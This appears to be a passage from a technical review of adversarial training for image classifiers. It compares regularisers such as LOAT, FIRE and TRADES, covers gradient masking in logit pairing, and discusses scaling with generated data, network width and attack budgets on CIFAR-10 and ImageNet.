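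These findings make it hard to blame LOAT for the collapse on SVHN. Plain TRADES on WRN-28-10 had already collapsed, with a gap of almost 40 points between PGD-40 and AutoAttack, and so had squared-error TRADES, with 69.10% accuracy under PGD-40 and 15.77% under AutoAttack. SLORE narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES on WRN-28-10 from 15.17% to 49.25%, but lowered that of squared-error TRADES on PreResNet-18 from 41.38% to 13.48%, while PGD-40 accuracy rose from 66.64% to 73.38%. If collapse depends partly on the random seed, one or two bad runs out of three could produce swings of this size.

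The SVHN figures therefore do not show whether LOAT helps or harms. Yin and Ruan cite them, along with the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet figures, as further evidence that the method works. The 34-point gain for TRADES with SLORE mostly reflects how badly the baseline failed. Separate figures for Square Attack and a count of collapsed runs would help to settle the matter, because the rates Li and colleagues found come from CIFAR-100 and may not carry over to SVHN.

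### The earlier failure of logit pairing

LORE includes a weak form of adversarial logit pairing, which has a history of gradient masking. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced adversarial logit pairing together with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images. The paper reported the best accuracy of its time on ImageNet under white-box and black-box attacks.

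Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet model trained with adversarial logit pairing, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The method's inventors had reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The new attack reduced the released model's accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. The inventors replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

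The stronger attack was PGD with more steps. The original evaluation used 20 steps, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than that of an ordinary network, which slowed the attack but did not stop it.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) extended the test to several models and datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They tuned PGD's step size and number of steps, restarted it many times from random points, and counted an image as robust only if every restart failed. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at 16/255, twice the usual budget, on 1,000 test images. The third method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits.

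| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps and 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean cross-entropy | 71.5 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Half and half, with adversarial logit pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Attacked images only | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
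| Attacked images only, with adversarial logit pairing | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Under the default attack, logit squeezing looked the most robust and also had the highest clean accuracy. The stronger attack reduced its accuracy under attack to 1.7%. On MNIST, its accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing had distorted the loss surface without providing real robustness.

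Adversarial logit pairing did better, keeping some robustness even under the strongest attack. It raised robust accuracy by about three points when added to training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, but by nothing when added to training on attacked images alone. Mosbach and colleagues found a much smaller improvement than originally claimed, and they weren't sure that all of it was real. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding pairing to training on attacked images alone raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

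LORE may still be sound despite these results, because it is always added to adversarial training, where pairing was roughly neutral or mildly helpful, and its weight is small. But the results do show that gains under a default PGD attack are poor evidence that a penalty on a network's outputs, such as SLORE or LORE, improves robustness. TRADES and FIRE are similar, since both penalise the gap between clean and attacked predictions, and this similarity led Li and colleagues to examine TRADES. FIRE's results are more reliable because they were measured with AutoAttack.

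Yin and Ruan compared SLORE with adversarial logit pairing by adding each to PGD-AT on ResNet-18. SLORE reached 83.41% clean accuracy and 46.50% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 81.26% and 45.90% for logit pairing. They did not report AutoAttack results for this comparison either.

### Untested settings and later papers

Yin and Ruan trained and tested LOAT only at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Picot and colleagues used the same budget for FIRE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.3 on MNIST, and gave no ℓ2 results. Neither paper shows how the gains change with the attack budget. This could matter particularly for FIRE, because its advantage over KL should fade at small budgets, where attacks change predictions less.

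Neither paper compares the two regularisers. FIRE was about three years old when LOAT appeared, but Yin and Ruan don't include it among their baselines. The published figures can't replace a direct test, because the papers' TRADES baselines differ so much. On WRN-34-10, TRADES with LORE scored 47.84% under PGD-20 and FIRE scored 51.45% under the stronger AutoAttack, but the LOAT paper's TRADES baseline was weaker than the FIRE paper's.

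Independent replications of either method are hard to find, and neither seems to have become a standard baseline. When Wang and colleagues tested Generalist++ in 2025, they compared it with PGD-AT and seven methods for improving clean accuracy, including TRADES at β = 1, Pang and colleagues' squared-error method and Friendly Adversarial Training, which uses milder attacks during training. They didn't include FIRE or LOAT. The evidence for both therefore comes almost entirely from their inventors' own experiments, though being left out of a comparison doesn't suggest that a method fails.

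## Does the cost shrink with more data, other architectures or a smaller budget?

In Yin and Ruan's tests, training for four times as long raised the robust accuracy of TRADES more than any version of LOAT did. More training images, larger networks and smaller attack budgets can also change clean accuracy by several percentage points, while changing the regulariser usually moves it by one or two. Varying these factors also helps to separate the four explanations for the drop in clean accuracy, because no single change would fix fragile features, a shortage of examples, a flawed loss function and a small network all at once.

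### Training on generated images

A diffusion model generates images by turning random noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to generate up to 50 million new images, each for a chosen class. They then trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with TRADES at β = 5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, 30% original and 70% generated, so the extra images didn't lengthen training. The table gives accuracies in percent.

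| Generated images | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 91.15 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Adding 500,000 generated images to the training data raised clean accuracy by 6.2 points and robust accuracy by 8.4. It also ended robust overfitting, which had lowered the network's robust accuracy by 9 points between its best epoch and its last. Carmon and colleagues had raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 4.8 points with 500,000 real photographs, so generated images seem to work at least as well.

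Accuracy levels off after a million images partly because training lasts only 400 epochs. In that time the network trains on 14 million generated images, which leaves most of a 50-million set unused. With 20 million images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised clean accuracy from 91.45% to 92.54% and robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. A larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs with 50 million images.

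These gains support the view that a shortage of examples causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, but the training method is also partly responsible. The generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so those images already held the information that the better classifier used, and adversarial training on them alone failed to extract it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used what a diffusion model has learned in another way, by training classifiers to align their internal values with the model's. This improved adversarial training across the settings and datasets tested.

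Information from outside the training set also seems to help. On Tiny-ImageNet, a generator trained on that dataset alone raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on all of ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30% in the same number of epochs. However, Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have seen some of the test images.

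Generated images also reduced how much β changes the two accuracies. With a million generated images, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep without extra images, on a smaller network and with a weaker attack, the same change raised clean accuracy by 3.50 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.42. Raising β from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.87 points and didn't improve robustness.

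### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using TRADES at β = 5. Then they fitted a formula to the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

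$$L = \frac{A}{N^{u}} + \frac{B}{D^{v}} + E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the constants come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if the network and dataset were infinitely large. B and E depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score for how much a set of generated images differs from real ones.

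The fit gave a floor of E = 0.56 for images from one of the better generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. A floor of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. A second formula, designed to capture overfitting to poor images, gave a floor of 0.52 for perfect images.

With good images, the most efficient use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. According to the fit, with 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. This supports both the data-shortage and network-complexity views, since neither factor alone is the bottleneck. With the worst images tested, more of the computation should go to the network.

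A model designed on these principles, WRN-94-16, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. A smaller one, with 79 million weights, reached 93.11% and 71.59% with the same training computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues' 267-million-weight model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

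The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data, from one family of networks and one loss function. It applies to robust accuracy, and the formula does not predict clean accuracy. Between the record of Wang, Pang and colleagues and that of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy rose by 3.02 points and clean accuracy by only 0.43.

WRN-94-16 still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench in April 2026. The second entry adds to the same network an operator that filters its internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operator lowered this to 73.10%, so the apparent gain came from hindering AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 model of Wang, Pang and colleagues led with 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy.

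The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have a clean accuracy of nearly 100%, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, about 6 points above that of the model with the robustness record. This gap doesn't strictly measure the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training, because the networks and training data differ. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, ordinary training of WRN-34-10 on the original images gave 95.29%, which is 1.6 points above the record model's clean accuracy. The true drop at this scale is probably between 1.6 and 6 points, and measuring it would require ordinary training of WRN-94-16 on the same generated images.

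### When the attack changes what people see

A robust accuracy of 90% may be the highest any classifier can reach at this budget without disagreeing with people. WRN-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three of Bartoldson and colleagues' team labelled the attacked versions of those images and were right about 64% of the time. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law.

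Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

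The study is small, and its participants knew the subject well, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the visible content unchanged. Earlier work had found that attacks fool people more easily when the target is a robust network. Robust networks seem to rely on features closer to those people use, so an attack must change those features to change the network's answer.

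These images partly support the view that the data force a choice. On about 7% of test images, the attacker can change the image so that most people would no longer give it the original label, and a classifier that keeps the label must disagree with them. This directly limits robust accuracy. It could also reduce clean accuracy if training attacks produce such images, because the network would then learn to call a picture of a deer a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that training attacks do this. If so, it would be an example of why Pang and colleagues object to keeping the label constant throughout the ball.

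The finding can hold even though the nearest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are more than 6ε apart, because an attacked horse can look like a deer without coming close to any photograph of a deer in the dataset. A classifier that labels images by their nearest neighbour could pass the robustness test on that image and still disagree with people about it.

### Larger networks lose less

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on network size on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ten convolutional networks from scratch with identical settings, once normally and once with PGD-AT at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, that budget moves each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

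| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-4 | 77.91 | 69.67 | 8.24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37 | 66.12 | 11.25 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32 | 65.92 | 11.40 |
| WRN-50-2 | 76.97 | 66.90 | 10.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 62.83 | 12.97 |
| VGG16 | 73.66 | 56.78 | 16.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79 | 53.12 | 16.67 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26 | 50.05 | 15.21 |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25 | 42.87 | 21.38 |
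| MNASNet | 60.97 | 41.03 | 19.94 |

WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. Quadrupling the width reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 12.97 to 8.24 points, while raising clean accuracy under ordinary training by only 2.11 points. This agrees with early experiments by Mądry and colleagues and supports the view that adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training does.

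However, the number of weights alone doesn't predict the loss of clean accuracy. VGG16 has more than five times as many weights as ResNet-50 and lost nearly 4 points more, but MobileNet-v2 has a small fraction of VGG16's weights and lost only slightly less than VGG16. How the weights are arranged seems to matter too, which is another reason to doubt explanations that reduce complexity to a single number.

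Salman and colleagues report only clean accuracy for these networks, so some of the differences in lost accuracy could reflect differences in robustness. Training details also affect the results. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at the same ℓ2 budget in *robustness*, a 2019 software library from Mądry's research group, has a clean accuracy of 57.90%, almost 5 points lower than Salman and colleagues' version. Salman and colleagues used only three attack steps in training, and a weak training attack could explain some of the gap.

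### Transformers and sparse fine-tuning

Vision transformers such as ViT-B divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, whereas convolutional networks apply small local filters. Wang, Ding and Wang adversarially trained three transformers and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, after ordinary training on ImageNet. Under the PGD-20 attack, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 48.95%, compared with 43.60% for ViT-B, 42.60% for the smaller ViT-S and 39.03% for Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within local windows.

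The convolutional network was the most robust, although the theoretical bounds on Fisher information had ranked a ViT-B ahead of three convolutional networks. Transformers may be at a disadvantage on 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the order could differ on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.22 points for ViT-B, 11.40 for ViT-S and 15.26 for Swin-B. These drops are no smaller than those of typical convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

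Wang, Ding and Wang also tested whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by altering weights that don't need to change. They ran one epoch of adversarial training on ViT-B and added up the size of the gradient for each weight. The 5% of weights with the largest sums accounted for 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in an adversarially trained ViT-B cut its PGD-20 accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it to 39.48%. Their method, SAFT, trains only the high-gradient weights and leaves the rest as they were after ordinary training.

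| Share of weights selected for training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51 | 40.82 |
| 3% | 81.56 | 41.20 |
| 5% | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| 7% | 82.66 | 41.68 |
| All | 85.04 | 41.16 |

Clean accuracy rose as more weights became trainable, while robust accuracy hardly changed. If needless changes to the other weights caused the drop in clean accuracy, freezing those weights should have prevented it. Training a small set of weights is enough for robustness, but also recovering clean accuracy seems to require training the whole network, which again favours the complexity view. The result depends somewhat on the loss function. With TRADES, SAFT had 0.76 points more clean accuracy than full training and 0.34 points less robust accuracy. With MART, it was more than 4 points worse on both.

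SAFT did better than low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable modules to a frozen network. Other researchers have used LoRA to make vision-language models more robust. On ViT-B, LoRA reached 79.51% clean and 38.63% robust accuracy. The comparison covered only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how much accuracy models that match images to text lose when they are made more robust.

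Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a fully trained ViT-B by 21.96 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.12 on Tiny-ImageNet, twice the loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet each have 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The data-shortage view predicts this larger loss, although finer distinctions between 100 or 200 classes may also depend more on fragile features.

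### Clean accuracy against the attack budget

Salman and colleagues trained the same networks with PGD-AT at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, so their results show how the loss of clean accuracy grows with the budget. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy in percent after training at each budget.

| ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 |
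| 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 |
| 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 |
| 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 |
| 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 |
| 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 |

Each doubling of the budget multiplied the drop in clean accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0. For ResNet-50 the factor was almost constant at 1.8, and the drop grew from 2.07 points at 0.5/255 to 21.27 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found that the drop slightly more than doubled. Both results are well below the fourfold growth expected for ideal classifiers with smooth boundaries, so the shift between those classifiers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for small budgets.

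The first step, to a budget of 0.5/255, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 3.66 points, although a change that small is invisible and less than the difference between two neighbouring colour values in an ordinary image file. Attacks that change what people see therefore can't explain this loss. Fragile features could, since even a tiny budget may destroy the weakest of them, but the loss should then be similar for every network. WRN-50-2 lost only 1.15 points, so at least part of the loss at this budget depends on the size of the network.

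With ℓ2 attacks, the cost begins more gently.

| ℓ2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
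| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

Three of the four networks had slightly higher clean accuracy after adversarial training at a budget of 0.01 than after ordinary training. The largest gain was 0.29 points, for WRN-50-2 at a budget of 0.03. Differences this small could be chance, but WRN-50-2 was more accurate than after ordinary training at all three of the smallest budgets. At a budget of 1, clean accuracy fell by 7.47 points for ResNet-18 and 2.40 for WRN-50-4, so width also helps well below the budget of 3 used to compare architectures.

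MadryLab's ResNet-50 models for CIFAR-10 also come with robust accuracies, measured with 100 steps of PGD at several ℓ2 budgets.

| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25 | 7.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 92.77 | 81.19 | 62.13 | 20.66 |
| 0.5 | 90.83 | 82.31 | 70.11 | 40.22 |
| 1.0 | 81.62 | 75.53 | 68.61 | 52.61 |

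On CIFAR-10, doubling the training budget from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the loss of clean accuracy from 2.48 to 4.42 points. Doubling it again raised the loss to 13.63 points, a steeper rise at large budgets than on ImageNet. Training at a larger budget than the expected attack can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness to that attack. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.5 on clean images and on attacks of 0.25 and 0.5. On ImageNet, training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 62.42% to 47.91% and left accuracy under a 4/255 attack at about 33%.

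More data also reduces the loss of clean accuracy at these budgets. With 50 million generated images and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a WRN-70-16 trained by Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.86% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than MadryLab's ordinarily trained ResNet-50 achieved, although the larger network would presumably do better still with ordinary training on the same images.

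### Bias and variance as the budget grows

A classifier's error on new images can come from bias, meaning mistakes that persist whatever training sample it gets, or from variance, meaning sensitivity to the particular sample. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured the two separately by training networks on different halves of the training set and comparing their predictions on clean test images. They measured bias as the squared distance from the average prediction to the correct label, and variance as the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their average.

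Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), so the bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each network's prediction is 0.2 away from the average in both entries, so the variance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The bias and variance add up to the networks' average squared error, 0.26.

Yu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 20/255. Bias rose steadily with the budget and made up most of the error. Variance rose until about the budget at which the network could no longer fit all of its attacked training images, then fell. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class selection from ImageNet and with ℓ2 attacks.

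High bias in adversarially trained networks can come from too little data, although it is usually a sign that a model is too simple. Yu and colleagues measured bias at a fixed sample size, and networks trained on small samples can all make the same mistake, for instance by ignoring a feature that is hard to learn robustly. When Yu and colleagues added unlabelled images to the training, both bias and variance fell. Starting from a network already trained adversarially on other data lowered mainly the bias. Early stopping lowered only the variance and slightly raised the bias, which fits its failure to recover clean accuracy in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

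The evidence on width is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, wider networks reduce variance but not bias. According to its appendix, bias falls steadily with width, while variance stays about level once the network is wide enough to fit the attacked images. In both accounts, widening an already wide network does little more to reduce bias. On ImageNet, where the networks are small relative to the task, Salman and colleagues still found large gains from width.

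Yu and colleagues also used the pattern to test explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. One common explanation is that the decision boundary becomes more jagged as it bends around attacked images. In a two-dimensional simulation of this, variance rose steadily with the budget, whereas in real networks it rose and then fell. With ten or more dimensions, the same problem did reproduce the rise and fall. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable feature and many weak ones, also reproduced it, except that bias dipped slightly before it rose. The fragile-feature explanation is therefore mostly consistent with the pattern. But a mixture of two Gaussian classes with no special reliable feature also mostly reproduced the pattern, so the test can't single out that explanation.

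### Attacked images that raise clean accuracy

Adversarial examples can also improve clean accuracy if training handles them differently. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked images together, with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind and all other weights shared. At test time, the network uses only the batch normalisation layers for clean images (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021).

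AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points on clean ImageNet, 6.5 points on ImageNet-C (corrupted images) and 7.0 points on ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs). With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra data. The gains grew with network size, as expected if a network needs spare capacity to learn from both clean and adversarial images.

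This result favours the view that the training method is at fault, because attacked images in themselves didn't lower accuracy. But Xie and colleagues aimed for clean accuracy, and their network is probably not robust. Waseda and colleagues' ARAT, which keeps the layers for attacked images instead, gained clean accuracy but lost almost all its robustness when tested with the layers for clean images. Separate layers therefore allow an accurate classifier and a robust one to share a single set of weights, but whether one classifier can be both remains open.

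With five attack steps, AdvProp also needs about seven passes through the network for each training image, instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs, to match the computation of ordinary training, severely reduced its accuracy, to 66.8%. The paper proposes ways of making the attacked images with less computation.

Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy when a network is reused on a different dataset. Salman and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for each of 12 other datasets. The best robust network reached 95.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.29% and 60.08% for the best ordinary one. When they retrained all the weights, the advantage shrank to 0.98 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.02 on CIFAR-100. Across the 12 datasets, robust networks matched or beat ordinary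 ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

The best ℓ2 training budget for this purpose was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that image resolution explains the difference. Enlarging a CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into many, which moves the classes further apart, so a network that ignores small changes loses less of what distinguishes them.
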